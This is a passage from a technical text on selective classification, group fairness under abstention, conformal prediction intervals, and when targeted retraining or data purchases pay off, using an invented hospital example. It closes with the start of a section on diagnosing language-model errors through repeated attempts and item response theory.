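The hospital's model is right about 88.25% of patients, so with a perfect ranking it could answer for that share without error. If it answered for 95% of patients, its accuracy would be 92.9%. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot call the difference between this ideal accuracy and the model's actual accuracy the selective-classification gap, and bound it by the sum of five terms.

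| Term | What it measures | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Error that the best possible model would still make on the answered cases | Better labels, though not if the cause is chance |
| Capacity | Further error on those cases because the model falls short of the best possible one | A more flexible model |
| Ranking | Accuracy lost by answering the wrong cases | A score that reorders cases |
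| Sampling | Uncertainty from measuring on a limited number of cases | More held-out data |
| Training and shift | Imperfect training, and differences between the training data and the cases in use | Better training, methods that adapt to the new data |

The terms work best as a checklist because they overlap. Noise and capacity, as described in the table, already add up to all the error on the answered cases. The published formula for capacity is also faulty, since it gives zero for a model that always answers "yes", even if most of those answers are wrong.

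The experiments are more convincing than the formula. Rabanser and Papernot first used artificial data in which two crescent-shaped classes overlap to varying degrees. More overlap lowered accuracy at every answer rate, and a simple linear model fell further short of the ideal than a small neural network. On photos, the gap was larger for simpler networks and for pictures whose labels people disagreed about. The gap also grew when the test data differed from the training data, as with corrupted pictures and tissue images from a different hospital system. The more the data shifted, the less abstention helped, because the models became confident about wrong answers.

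Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most among the confidence-scoring methods compared on CIFAR-100. Temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities, made the probabilities more accurate but left the gap largely unchanged.

Rescaling barely helps because it hardly changes the order of the cases. If the hospital answers for the 9,000 patients with the most confident predictions, halving every patient's stated chance of error leaves the same 9,000 at the top. Temperature scaling never changes the order when there are two classes, and can change it only slightly when there are more. Some other methods make the order worse. Histogram binning, for example, gives all patients within a range of confidence the same value, so the choice among them becomes random.

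Rescaling is still worthwhile for a hospital that uses the cost rule, because the rule compares a probability with a fixed number. If the model gives a group a 10% chance of return when 30% return, a hospital following the rule will wrongly predict instead of abstaining, even if its reviewers make no mistakes. Correcting the 10% to 30% changes that decision. Correcting one group's probabilities can also improve the ranking, because it moves that group's patients relative to everyone else.

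Lavi and colleagues tested whether the Trajectory-based Difficulty Score (TDS) ranks cases better than simpler scores. They averaged the error over all answer rates and divided that average by the error when the model answers everything. Abstaining at random would give a ratio of 1. A perfect ranking for a model with the hospital's error rate would give about 0.06.

| Trees | Classification, TDS | Classification, model's confidence | Regression, TDS | Regression, ensemble variance |
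|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.716 | 0.725 | 0.486 | 0.319 |
| 300 | 0.716 | 0.725 | 0.404 | 0.343 |
| 1,000 | 0.668 | 0.711 | 0.291 | 0.351 |

In classification, the advantage of TDS is about 1% with 100 trees and 6% with 1,000. That is surprisingly small for a score whose rank correlation with the error is 0.904, and the published averages have no margins of error. A hospital with a small ensemble could reasonably skip TDS and use the model's own confidence.

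In regression, TDS was clearly worse than ensemble variance at 100 trees and better at 1,000. Ensemble variance measures how much models trained on different resamples of the data disagree. It takes more computing time because it requires several models, in this case eight. The rank correlation of TDS with regression errors fell from 0.425 to 0.317 as the number of trees grew, even though its results for abstention improved. For abstention, as in the search for hard cases, catching the few very large errors matters more than the overall rank correlation.

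### Who benefits from abstention

Abstention can lower the overall error rate while doing little for the group with the most errors. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested this on five datasets of photos, text and chest X-rays. Average accuracy rose on all five as the models abstained more. On a dataset of sentence pairs, when the model answered only half of the pairs, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second-worst. On celebrity photos, accuracy in the worst group fell.

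The explanation is how confident the model is when it is wrong. Jones and colleagues define a prediction's margin as the model's confidence, made negative if the prediction is wrong. A confidence threshold removes predictions with margins near zero. In a group with high accuracy, most wrong predictions have margins near zero, so the threshold removes a large share of them. In a group where most predictions are wrong, the correct ones have margins near zero, so the threshold removes those instead.

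The table below shows the effect on three invented groups. Their margins follow bell curves of the same width, and the model abstains when its confidence is below one standard deviation.

| Error rate when answering everyone | Share answered | Error rate on those answered |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 74% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 38% | 17% |
| 60% | 33% | 68% |

The model abstains much more often on the second group than on the first, but the ratio between their error rates grows from 6 to about 30. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of symmetric margin distributions, stricter thresholds raise accuracy in groups that start above 50% and lower it in groups that start below 50%.

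Confident mistakes often come from a misleading cue. In the X-ray data, the task was to detect fluid around the lung, which doctors commonly treat with a chest tube. A network can learn to rely on the tube and confidently miss patients who have fluid but no tube. These may be untreated patients, who have the most to gain from a correct prediction.

Jones and colleagues propose a remedy called group DRO, which trains the model to minimise its loss on the worst-off group. This brought the groups' accuracies closer together when the model answered every case, and abstaining then improved accuracy in every group. The method requires a group label for each training case.

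Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, got the opposite result with online comments. With standard training, answering 70% of comments cut the overall error rate from 5.35% to 0.75%. With group DRO, the error rate rose as the model abstained more. But group DRO had not equalised the groups to begin with. The error rate for comments that mention white people was 20.5 points above that for comments mentioning no group, compared with 19.9 points under standard training. The remedy of Jones and colleagues depends on closing such gaps first, so Surana's result does not refute it. Because group DRO may fail to close them, the hospital should check each group's error rate before it relies on abstention.

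Even with standard training, the result depended on the group. When the model answered 80% of comments, the gap for those mentioning Muslims shrank from 9.3 points to 0.8, while the gap for those mentioning white people was still 13.5 points. The test included only 276 comments mentioning white people, so that last figure is rough, but it fits the pattern of confident mistakes.

Abstentions can also fall unevenly across groups. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that uncertainty tends to be concentrated in under-represented groups, so a confidence threshold sends more of their cases to review. Review helps these patients if the reviewers are better than the model, but a long wait for it is bad for them. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) warns that an institution could use uncertainty as a pretext to avoid deciding on people it prefers not to serve. Publishing each group's answer rate,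 waiting time and final error rate would make this easier to notice.

Lenders and colleagues use abstention to reduce unfairness directly. Their method looks for readable rules that predict a bad outcome much more often for one group than for similar people outside it. In their example, a model predicts a low income for 90% of Black people with a master's degree but only 40% of other people with the same degree. If a case fits such a rule, the method compares it with its nearest neighbours inside and outside a favoured group. If the prediction then appears unfair, the method automatically reverses it when the model is uncertain, and otherwise sends it to a person along with the rule that flagged it.

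This reduced differences between groups among the cases the model answered. The automatic reversal seems risky in a hospital because it changes a decision without anyone looking at the case. The method could send those cases to review as well.

### Prediction intervals by difficulty or by group

For group C, the hospital decided to predict and show the uncertainty. If the outcome is a number, such as days in hospital, it can show an interval, using conformal prediction to set the width from past errors. For a 90% interval, the hospital would sort the model's absolute errors on n held-out patients from smallest to largest and take the one at position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up. With 99 patients, this is the 90th error. If that error is five days, the interval is the prediction plus or minus five days.

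On average, at least 90% of such intervals contain the true value, provided that new patients come from the same source as the held-out ones. We call this share the hit rate, though papers usually call it coverage. The guarantee holds only for patients as a whole, so intervals of plus or minus five days could contain the true stay for 99% of easy patients and 81% of hard ones, which averages 90% if the two groups are the same size.

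The usual fix is to set the interval width separately for each difficulty level or group. Lavi and colleagues split held-out cases into ten equal bins by TDS and gave each bin its own width. In regression with 100 trees, the hit rate in the worst bin missed its target by 2.7 points, compared with 20.5 points when all cases had the same width. Their intervals were also slightly narrower on average. The comparison favours their method because they judged all methods on bins of the score that theirs used for calibration, but that alone probably doesn't explain such a large difference.

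For yes/no outcomes, conformal prediction gives a set of plausible answers, and a set containing both answers counts as abstaining. Calibrating each bin separately reduced the worst deviation from 33.9 points to 3.6. The average set grew from 1.03 answers to 1.10, so the method gave a single answer less often.

Calibrating by group is harder because some groups are tiny. In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked intervals for the future test results of people at risk of Alzheimer's disease, using two sets of patients and two forecasting models. They report that intervals calibrated on everyone had hit rates below target for high-risk groups in 57 of 68 checks (84%). Elsewhere, the paper gives the share as 44% for intervals calibrated on everyone and 71% for intervals calibrated on each group, so the 57 probably counts checks that either method failed.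 Both methods often missed the target, for different reasons.

An interval calibrated on all patients is too narrow for a group with unusually large errors, and more data does not help unless the group gets its own width. Calibrating on the group alone fails if it has too few patients. With n patients, the widest interval the data can support extends to the largest error seen so far, and it covers a new patient with probability n/(n + 1). Five patients therefore support only 83% coverage, and a 95% interval needs at least 19.

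Zhong and colleagues address the first problem by giving each group its own interval width, and the second by using cross-fitted errors from all patients in the group. For people with severe symptoms on a dementia scale, intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time did so 82.5% of the time when calibrated on everyone, 77.5% when calibrated on the few held-out patients in the group, and 90% with the cross-fitted errors. The last intervals were about twice as wide. These figures come from only 40 visits, so each could easily be off by several points.

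Rafe and Das (2026), in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, argue that calibrating by group can overcorrect. They predicted 4,591 Americans' attitudes to AI on a five-point scale and split the respondents into 12 groups by race and education. The gap between the best and worst groups' hit rates averaged 13.5 points with one threshold for everyone and 14.7 points with a separate threshold for each group. Separate thresholds also made the sets of plausible answers slightly larger. In one group with only 45 calibration cases, they raised the hit rate from 86.7% to 92.5%, past the 90% target, and added 0.44 answers to the average set.

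Much of that 13.5-point difference is probably due to chance. With test groups this small, the best and worst of 12 groups would typically appear about 12 points apart even if every group had a true hit rate of 90%. Averaged over 100 random splits of the data, the hit rates under a single threshold ranged from 86.7% to 92.3%. The study is therefore weak evidence that calibrating by group makes intervals less fair, but it shows that thresholds based on a few dozen people are unstable.

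Rafe and Das also tried a compromise that averages the two thresholds, giving the group's own threshold a weight of n/(n + 50), where n is its number of calibration cases. This brought the difference to 13.3 points, with a smaller increase in set size. The compromise is reasonable when small groups have typical errors, but when a small group has unusually large errors, averaging pulls the interval towards a width that is too narrow. Zhong and colleagues avoid this by using the wider of the group's own interval and the one for everyone.

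Dividing the hospital's 10,000 audit patients into ten difficulty bins would put 1,000 in each, which is enough. Group C's 200 patients are enough to give the group its own 90% interval, whose true hit rate would typically be within about 2 points of the target. A group of 12 patients is too small to support a 95% interval, and Zhong and colleagues found that groups of about that size could stay below target even after all their corrections. For such a group, the hospital should show the wider interval and mark it as unreliable, or have someone review the case if the cost rule allows it.

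## When targeted retraining is worth its cost

Abstaining on group A costs the hospital $25 per patient in reviews for as long as the rule is in place. Targeted retraining means training the model again after adding or up-weighting rows from a chosen hard group. It costs more at the start but could make most of those reviews unnecessary.

### Savings against the best alternative

The yearly saving from retraining is

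cases per year × (cost per case under the cheapest alternative − cost per case after retraining)

Suppose the hospital discharges 100,000 patients a year, so about 5,000 belong to group A. An error still costs $100 and a review $25. Each new labelled row costs $20, and each retraining costs $10,000, mostly for re-validating the model before release. Buying 1,200 rows for group A and retraining once therefore costs 1,200 × $20 + $10,000 = $34,000.

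Prediction errors for group A currently cost $150,000 a year. Sending everyone in the group to reviewers who make no mistakes would cost $125,000. The table shows how much 1,600 rows would save under each of the three learning curves that fitted group A's results about equally well.

| Assumed floor | Error at 1,600 rows | Yearly saving against predicting now | Yearly saving against abstaining | Net gain over three years against abstaining |
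|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.0% | $60,000 | $35,000 | $71,000 |
| 10% | 20.0% | $50,000 | $25,000 | $41,000 |
| 20% | 23.3% | $33,000 | $8,000 | −$9,000 |

On the middle curve, a hospital that compares retraining only with its current bad predictions would expect to save $50,000 a year. If it could abstain from those predictions instead, the true saving from retraining would be $25,000. The purchase is still a good bet over three years. If only the last two curves were possible, the hospital would lose money on average only if the pessimistic one were more than 80% likely.

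Whether retraining is worth its cost also depends on the reviewers' error rate, so the hospital should measure that rate before buying any data. At 5%, abstaining costs as much as predicting, and the middle curve's saving goes back up to $50,000.

Buying a small amount of data may save nothing. The retrained model has to get group A's error rate below 25% to beat perfect reviewers, which takes about 710 rows on the middle curve and 960 on the pessimistic one. Buying only 300 rows would cost $16,000, and the hospital would still be better off abstaining.

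Large purchases bring diminishing returns. Adding 4,800 rows to the 1,200 would cost another $106,000. On the middle curve, the added rows would cut the error rate from 20% to 15% and save another $25,000 a year, so the hospital would need more than four years to recover the money. On the pessimistic curve, it would need more than nine years.

If the error follows floor + a × n^(−b), the most profitable number of rows is

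n\* = (abV/c)^(1/(b + 1))

where c is the price of a row and V is what the hospital would save if it avoided an error on every case while the model is in use. Beyond n\*, the next row costs more than it saves. For three years of group A patients, V is 5,000 × $100 × 3 = $1.5 million. With a = 4 and b = ½, n\* is about 2,800 rows, while the pessimistic curve gives about 1,800. The formula ignores the fixed $10,000 and the option to abstain, so even the best-sized purchase can lose money.

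The decision is easier for the other two groups. Group B needs a more flexible model but no new rows. For its 20,000 patients a year, abstaining costs $500,000 and the new model's errors would cost $300,000, so a $10,000 retraining would save $200,000 a year. The hospital should start there, and if it releases both changes together, the only added cost for group A is its labels. For group C, even the most optimistic curve discussed earlier cuts the error rate by just 2 points at 1,600 rows, which would cost $34,000 and save $4,000 a year.

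Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, express the same trade-off as a ratio,

α = c / (eN)

where c is now the cost of retraining, e the cost of an error and N the number of predictions in a period. For the hospital's purchase, α is $34,000 / ($100 × 100,000) = 0.0034. Retraining pays for itself within a year if it saves as much as a fall of 0.34 points in the overall error rate. Compared with predicting badly, the new rows for group A achieve 0.5 points. Compared with abstaining, they achieve the equivalent of only 0.25.

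Regol and colleagues include easily forgotten items in the cost of retraining, such as staff time for deployment and maintenance, data cleaning, and the risk of any new model. They mainly study models that go out of date as the data changes. Methods that retrain whenever they detect a change retrained far too often when retraining was expensive. Their method forecasts how well the old and new models will perform, and it outperformed the alternatives on seven datasets. They give a formula for the largest number of retrainings that could be worthwhile, but it fails for short horizons. With one period left, it can rule out a retraining that would save twice its cost.

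### Dividing a budget among groups

A hospital with ten hard groups and one budget has to decide how many rows to buy for each. Tae and Whang (2021), in *Slice Tuner*, automate this decision. Their system fits a learning curve b_i × n^(−a_i) to each group i, then chooses the numbers of new rows d_i that minimise

Σ L_i + λ Σ max(0, L_i/A − 1), subject to Σ C_i d_i = B

Here L_i is the loss the curve predicts for group i after the purchase, A is the current average loss, C_i is the price of one row for group i, and B is the budget. The second sum penalises groups whose predicted loss stays above A, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Groups with steeper curves get more rows.

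Fitting each group's curve separately would take hundreds of training runs. Tae and Whang instead train each model on the same percentage of every group and measure its loss on each group. In one test, this cut computing time from 20,275 seconds to 1,847 with similar results.

The system can spend the whole budget at once or in rounds. In each round, it limits how much the size ratio of the largest group to the smallest can change, buys some of the rows, and fits the curves again. The table compares the two approaches. The gap is the largest difference between any group's loss and the overall loss.

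| Dataset | Loss before | Loss, one purchase | Loss, several rounds | Gap before | Gap, one purchase | Gap, several rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing photos | 0.423 | 0.327 | 0.302 | 0.617 | 0.542 | 0.319 |
| Clothing photos and digits | 0.299 | 0.266 | 0.227 | 0.691 | 1.169 | 0.398 |
| Faces | 0.590 | 0.578 | 0.572 | 0.207 | 0.197 | 0.184 |
| Census incomes | 0.264 | 0.253 | 0.252 | 0.168 | 0.150 | 0.144 |

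On the second dataset, buying all the new rows at once widened the largest gap by 69%. The system bought 2,557 of the 6,000 rows for one group and none for another, which received 818 to 1,225 rows when the system bought in rounds. The first curves were evidently inaccurate for both groups, and a single purchase left no chance to correct them.

Tae and Whang also compared Slice Tuner with two simple rules, buying the same number of rows for every group and topping all the groups up to the same size. These rules are identical when the groups start at the same size, as they did in a test on clothing photos. With 3,000 new rows, the simple rules gave a loss of 0.355, against 0.341 for Slice Tuner. The average gap differed more, at 0.230 against 0.173. On the combined clothing and digit images, the simple rules needed 15% to 100% more budget to reach the same loss as Slice Tuner. Slice Tuner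 had an advantage even when each group began with only 30 clothing photos and the curves were very noisy.

The price of collecting an example can also differ between groups. Tae and Whang paid online workers to find photos of faces, and a photo of an Indian woman took 105 seconds to find on average, compared with 68 for a photo of a Black man. They set C_i in proportion to this time.

A hospital would need to multiply each L_i in the formula by the group's number of cases and its cost per error. The first sum weights every group equally, but an error rate in group B affects ten times as many patients as the same rate in group C. Tae and Whang also use curves with no floor, on the grounds that these fit better when a group has little data. For group A, leaving out the floor means assuming the most optimistic row of the first table.

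### Buying the hardest cases first

Once the hospital has chosen a group, it has to choose which patients to label. Group A has 5,000 new patients a year, and the hospital wants to label 1,200. With active learning methods, the hospital ranks the unlabelled cases and buys labels for those at the top.

To test their Trajectory-based Difficulty Score (TDS), Lavi and colleagues trained boosted trees on 20% of each dataset and treated another 60% as an unlabelled pool. In each of 30 rounds, they scored the pool, added the hardest cases with their labels, and retrained. To avoid filling the training set with outliers, they mixed in representative cases in the first three rounds for regression and in every round for classification. A second version selected cases by segment. It clustered the hardest cases by their SHAP values, then added the hardest cases that fell inside the ranges of the worst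 clusters.

The regression columns below give the average error over the whole learning process. The classification columns give the final log loss, a measure that penalizes confident mistakes. Lower values are better in both.

| Method | Regression, 100 trees | 300 trees | 1,000 trees | Classification, 100 trees | 300 trees | 1,000 trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDS | 13.09 | 12.37 | 12.44 | 0.5896 | 0.5815 | 0.5655 |
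| TDS by segment | 13.90 | 13.01 | 13.27 | 0.5905 | 0.5873 | 0.5724 |
| Disagreement among five models | 13.45 | 12.62 | 12.43 | 0.5927 | 0.5849 | 0.5668 |
| Random | 14.14 | 13.15 | 12.96 | 0.5934 | 0.5853 | 0.5672 |

In regression, TDS beat random choice by 7% with 100 trees and by 4% with 1,000. Part of that lead may come from the regression experiments' use of the loss trajectory, which requires labels a real buyer would not have. The averages also mix outcomes in different units. With 1,000 trees, the final error was about 0.5 on Russian house prices and about 6 on bike rentals, so the bike data affects the averages far more.

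Choosing cases by disagreement among five models worked about as well as using TDS with 1,000 trees. It took under 2 seconds to choose all the cases, compared with roughly 27 seconds for TDS, so it is the more sensible method to try first.

The classification differences are small. With 100 trees, TDS lowered the log loss from 0.5934 to 0.5896, equivalent to raising the typical probability given to the correct answer from 55.2% to 55.5%. The published averages have no margins of error, so even the order of the methods is uncertain. TDS also started slowly and gained its advantage in the last quarter of the process.

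Picking by segment was second-best in classification with 100 trees but last of 11 methods with 300 and 1,000. In regression, it did better than random choice with the two smaller ensembles and worse with the largest. This is disappointing because the obvious way to use an error analysis is to describe a failing group and acquire more data from it.

The loose ranges described earlier are one likely reason. Another is that the method can't select hard cases outside the chosen segments, so the new rows resemble one another. Lavi and colleagues suggest that, where classes overlap, even ordinary TDS picks redundant cases near the boundary and distorts the mix of labels. Restricting selection to a few segments should make that worse.

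The method also has the buyer choose segments without checking why the model fails there. The intensive-care segment described earlier, for example, is probably hard because those patients' outcomes are uncertain, so buying more of its data resembles buying 1,200 more rows for group C. The most promising change seems to be to draw a learning curve for each segment first and drop the segments with flat curves, but nobody has yet tested whether this improves the method.

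### When the hardest cases are the wrong ones to buy

The hardest cases often include many that no model can learn from. *Mind Your Outliers!* (2021) examined why active learning failed to beat random choice in training models to answer questions about photos. Hard-to-learn examples made up 25% to 30% of the pool. Methods based on low confidence chose them because the models could not answer them, and methods based on variety chose them because they looked unlike the other examples. The models then failed to learn from them, so the methods kept choosing more. Active learning beat random choice once the researchers removed these examples from the pool.

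*Investigating Multi-source Active Learning for Natural Language Inference* (2023) found the same with text mixed from several sources. However, some of the hard examples were essential for good performance on new text, so discarding everything at the top of the ranking would also be a mistake.

A score may also misidentify which cases are informative. *When Active Learning Fails* (2025) predicted properties of materials and traced failures to uncertainty estimates that were unreliable outside the training distribution. Rescaling the estimates barely changed the results, since it doesn't change the order of the cases. This is a serious problem when a group is hard because the training data has few examples of it, since the score is least reliable for the cases the hospital wants to buy.

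Random choice is hard to beat on clinical data. *Actionwave* (2026) compared eight ways of choosing training data for predictions from patients' monitoring signals. On one intensive-care dataset, random choice did best with 30% of the data, with an average AUC of 0.590 against 0.606 for the full set. On surgical data, a chosen subset was enough to estimate a patient's current state under anaesthetic but not to predict later events, so a set of rows that suits one outcome may be a poor choice for another. However, *An Expanded Benchmark that Rediscovers and Affirms the Edge of Uncertainty Sampling* (2023) supports choosing the most uncertain cases on tabular data.

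The amount of data explains some of this disagreement. *Hard Way, The Only Way* (Dohmatob, 2026) analyses a linear model with N features and P training examples, where an example is hard if it lies close to the boundary between the two classes. When P is much larger than N, the best strategy is to keep only the 2N hardest examples. The error then shrinks in proportion to N/P instead of √(N/P). When P is much smaller than N, keeping the easiest examples can work better if the score identifies them accurately. With a less accurate score, using all the examples is best.

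These results assume that every label follows exactly from the features. In real hospital data, outcomes for patients near the dividing line are nearly random, so 2N such patients would make a very poor training set. The finding that the best difficulty to train on depends on the amount of data seems more general. *When Less Data Favors Smaller Teachers* (2026), which trains small networks to imitate larger ones, found that hard examples worked best with plenty of data, medium ones with less, and easy ones with very little.

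The turning point also depends on the model. *Useful to Whom?* (Liu, Yin and Han, 2026) compared easy images, which a network learns early in training, with images chosen to be spread across each class. A standard network did better with easy images up to 57 per class and with spread-out images beyond that. For a network twice as wide, trained on the same images, the turning point was 85. At 65 images per class, choosing the spread-out images that suited the standard network lowered the wider network's accuracy by about 3 points. For a different type of network, spread-out images worked better at every size tested. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) found a related pattern in language models, where larger models could use a larger share of the difficult examples.

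Group A has only 400 rows, so the hospital should choose most of its new patients at random from that group. The learning curve used randomly chosen rows, so its forecast applies only to rows chosen the same way. If the hospital wants to try a difficulty score, it could use one to choose half of the new patients and compare the results with those from the random half.

Any such score must be computable without the label. If the hospital bought data only on patients the model had wrongly predicted would stay at home, it would repeat the earlier mistake of retraining on group B's errors alone. It can avoid this by choosing patients by their features and keeping all of them, whatever their labels.

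### Copies, weights and synthetic cases

Copying existing rows takes almost no effort, but it adds no new information. In *Identifying Key Challenges of Hardness-Based Resampling*, Pukowski and Osmani (2025) tested how far it can help on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where every class has the same number of pictures but some classes are harder than others. Holding the total fixed, they removed easy pictures from easy classes and added pictures to hard classes, some of them copies and others blends of two similar pictures.

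The effect was negligible. On CIFAR-10, the share of hard-class pictures that the networks recognised changed by −0.07 to +0.24 percentage points, depending on the method. Making the classes more unequal did not help, and removing 552 suspect pictures from CIFAR-100 to reduce label errors did not change the conclusion.

Pukowski and Osmani did find a benefit when they removed data. After they discarded 70% of CIFAR-10, keeping more pictures from the hard classes gave 3% higher accuracy than keeping equal numbers from every class, and the gap in recognition rates fell from 0.35 to 0.1. The extra pictures were real and different from one another, which is probably why this worked when copying did not. This supports paying for data from new patients. Pukowski and Osmani call for methods that generate new samples, although they suspect that their difficulty scores may be poor guides to how much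 data a class needs.

Up-weighting has the same limit as copying, and it had almost no effect on any of the hospital's three groups.

Synthetic cases fall somewhere between copies and real data. Rao, Han and Huang (2026), in *AIA²*, add text written by a language model to groups in which some labels are scarce. Their method also removes a limitation of Slice Tuner, which needs someone to define the groups in advance. In each round of training it does the following:

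1. Cluster the training texts by their meaning and by the model's predictions.
2. Compare each cluster's mix of labels with the mix in the whole dataset.
3. For each label that is scarce in a cluster, pick the examples with the highest loss.
4. Have the language model write new versions of them, and keep those that differ in wording but get similar predictions.

Rao and colleagues tested this method on five datasets, including disaster tweets, business reviews and hate speech. On the worst-performing group, it beat the best competing method by 0.3 to 1.5 points. The competitors included several that give more weight to hard examples or groups. The new method's results had a standard deviation of 0.8 to 1.9 points between runs, so with averages over five runs, at most two of the five gains look reliable.

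Replacing the generated text with duplicates of the same examples lowered results for the worst group by 1.0 to 2.3 points on four datasets and raised them by 0.4 on the fifth. New wording therefore seems to add something beyond repetition. On the business reviews, accuracy also tended to improve most where the method had done most to correct a shortage of labels, with a rank correlation of 0.77 across 39 combinations of group and label.

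The method would be risky in a hospital. It treats any difference between a cluster's mix of labels and the overall mix as a shortage, but group C patients do return more often than most, so adding invented patients who stayed at home would teach the model too low a return rate for the group. It also starts from the examples with the highest loss, which are the most likely to have wrong labels, so a clerk's mistake could turn into several convincing false records. The language model can rewrite a tweet without changing its meaning, but nobody knows whether an invented patient would have returned.

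Synthetic rows are still worth trying because they are cheap. The hospital should measure the result only on real patients and not count synthetic rows when it fits a learning curve.

### Effects on other groups

Adding data for one group can raise the error for others. Tae and Whang tested this with photos of faces in eight groups defined by race and sex. They kept seven groups at 300 photos each and kept adding photos of white men. The loss rose for most of the other groups, and the effect grew as the group sizes became more unequal. The loss fell only for white women, whose photos were the most similar to the new ones.

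Even a slight effect of this kind could cancel the hospital's benefit. Group A makes up only 5% of its patients, so the $25,000 annual saving disappears if the error rate for the other 95,000 patients rises by 0.26 percentage points.

A rise that small is difficult to detect. The audit set has 9,500 patients outside group A, and the standard error of an error rate measured on them is about 0.3 points. Comparing the two models patient by patient is more precise. Suppose the new model is wrong about 107 patients the old model got right, and right about 83 the old model got wrong. That is a net increase of 24 errors, or 0.25 points. The standard error of this increase is roughly the square root of the 190 changes, which is 14 patients, or 0.15 points. The 9,500 patients would therefore provide only weak evidence of a rise, even one large enough to cancel the whole saving.

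If retraining seems to make predictions worse for the other groups, the hospital can give the new rows less weight or buy some rows for those groups. It can also use the retrained model only for group A and keep the old one for everyone else. The other groups' predictions then stay the same, but someone has to maintain two models.

### When to stop, and what to check before release

The hospital should keep buying batches only while it expects the next one to save more, over the time the model will remain in use, than it costs. It should forecast that saving by averaging over all the curves that fit the results so far.

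Buying in batches limits the loss if the forecast is wrong. The first 400 new rows cost $8,000, and a trial retraining that the hospital doesn't release adds little expense beyond computing. With 800 rows in total, the three curves predict an error rate between 23% and 26%. If the retrained model's error rate is still close to 30%, the hospital should stop buying rows and recheck whether under-represented data is causing the errors.

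If the error falls as expected, the hospital can continue to 1,600 rows and then fit the curves again. Another 1,200 rows would cost $34,000, including retraining. Over three years, they would save about $37,000 on the middle curve but only $18,000 on the pessimistic one. The hospital should stop at 1,600 rows unless the new results suggest a steeper curve.

Several checks are necessary before release:

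- **The new labels.** A second person should recheck a random sample of them. Rows collected while nurses were reviewing group A need particular care. If a nurse arranged extra help and the patient stayed at home because of it, the model will learn that such patients are safe without help.
- **Every group's error rate.** The hospital should compare the old and new models on the same patients, including groups it did not target. These patients should have played no part in choosing the rows or deciding when to stop.
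- **The predicted probabilities.** After the purchase, group A makes up 7.5% of the training data but still only 5% of use, so the hospital should check that the probabilities are still calibrated, both overall and within each group.
- **The abstention rule.** Difficulty scores, confidence thresholds and interval widths all belong to the old model, so the hospital has to compute them again. Group A should leave review only if its new error rate is below 25%, or below whatever limit the reviewers' own error rate implies.
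- **A month of parallel running.** The new model can make predictions for current patients while staff continue to act on the old one. A month would add about 8,300 patients to the comparison, some 420 of them from group A, and the old model stays available if the new one does worse.

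## Applying the diagnosis to large language models

Suppose the hospital also gives its nurses a large language model, a network trained on huge amounts of text to answer questions. When the model's answers are wrong, the hospital again wants to know why, but it can't run most of its earlier tests. Developers train these models on much of the public internet and often keep the exact text secret, so the hospital can't count the training examples. It can't draw a learning curve either, because that would require retraining the model on parts of the text. Held-out data is also hard to guarantee, because the training text may include any published question.

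The same language model writes letters, calculates doses and explains rules, and there are no feature columns to group its mistakes by. A mistake can also come from the prompt, the text the user gives the model. If the right dose depends on the patient's weight and the nurse leaves the weight out of the prompt, no model can reliably give the right dose.

To extend the invented example, the hospital writes 200 test questions on each of three topics: rarely used drugs, multi-step dose calculations, and doses for patients whose weight the nurse has not given. The model answers 30% of the questions on each topic wrong.

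### Success over repeated attempts

A language model usually picks each next word partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently across attempts. Its success rate on a question, the share of attempts that are right, is therefore a natural difficulty score. Three right answers in ten attempts give a success rate of 0.3.

Ten attempts at a question give only a rough estimate of the model's success rate on it. The standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7/10), or about 14 points, and getting it below 5 points takes roughly 100 attempts. Even if all ten attempts fail, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 26%. One attempt per question is still enough to estimate the error rate of a whole topic, because much of the noise averages out over 200 questions.

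It also helps to read the wrong answers, because they show whether taking a vote would fix the error. Suppose seven of ten attempts fail. If they give seven different doses, the right dose is the most common answer and would win the vote. If all seven give the same wrong dose, that dose would win. When nobody knows the right answer, the hospital can still measure how often the attempts agree, but it will miss any mistake the model makes every time.

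### Item response theory

A success rate describes difficulty for one model. Item response theory, the method from educational testing mentioned earlier, uses the answers of many. In its one-parameter form, also called the Rasch model, each model j has an ability θ_j, each question i has a difficulty β_i, and the probability of a right answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_j − β_i)))

Only the difference between ability and difficulty matters. When they are equal, the model has a 50% chance.

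| Difficulty of the question | Model with ability 1 | Model with ability 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 95% |
| 2 | 27% | 73% |
| 4 | 5% | 27% |

A program estimates the abilities and difficulties by searching for the values that best explain the recorded right and wrong answers. If every model has answered every question, ranking the questions by estimated difficulty gives essentially the same order as ranking them by the share of models that got them wrong. The method is more useful when different models answered different questions, because it accounts for the models' abilities. A 27% success rate among models of ability 1 indicates a difficulty of 2, but the same rate among models of ability 3 indicates a difficulty of 4.

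The estimates also help diagnose failures. If the formula gives the hospital's model a 95% chance on a question and it succeeds in only 10% of attempts, the problem is probably in that model or its training data, because weaker models can answer the question. If nearly all models fail, the question may be very hard, but it may also be ambiguous or have a wrong answer in the key. The one-parameter formula cannot distinguish these cases because it assumes that stronger models always do better, so the hospital should check whether stronger models do better on that question.

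*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) used public results to estimate the difficulty of each question in six maths, science and reasoning benchmarks. Each benchmark had answers from 4,354 to 5,870 models, although many were probably variants of the same few. The estimates also ranked questions sensibly for newer models not used in the fitting, whose accuracy fell steadily from the easiest tenth of questions to the hardest.

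The difficulty estimates had little relation to what people find hard. The correlation between estimated difficulty and the number of reasoning steps was 0.49 on one set of maths problems and −0.08 on another. The hospital therefore shouldn't rely on its doctors to guess which questions the model will get wrong.

### Grouping failures by skill

With no columns to search, the hospital can group questions by the skill they require. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, do this in four steps:

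1. A language model describes the skill that each test question requires, without mentioning the question's specific content.
2. A second network turns each description into an embedding.
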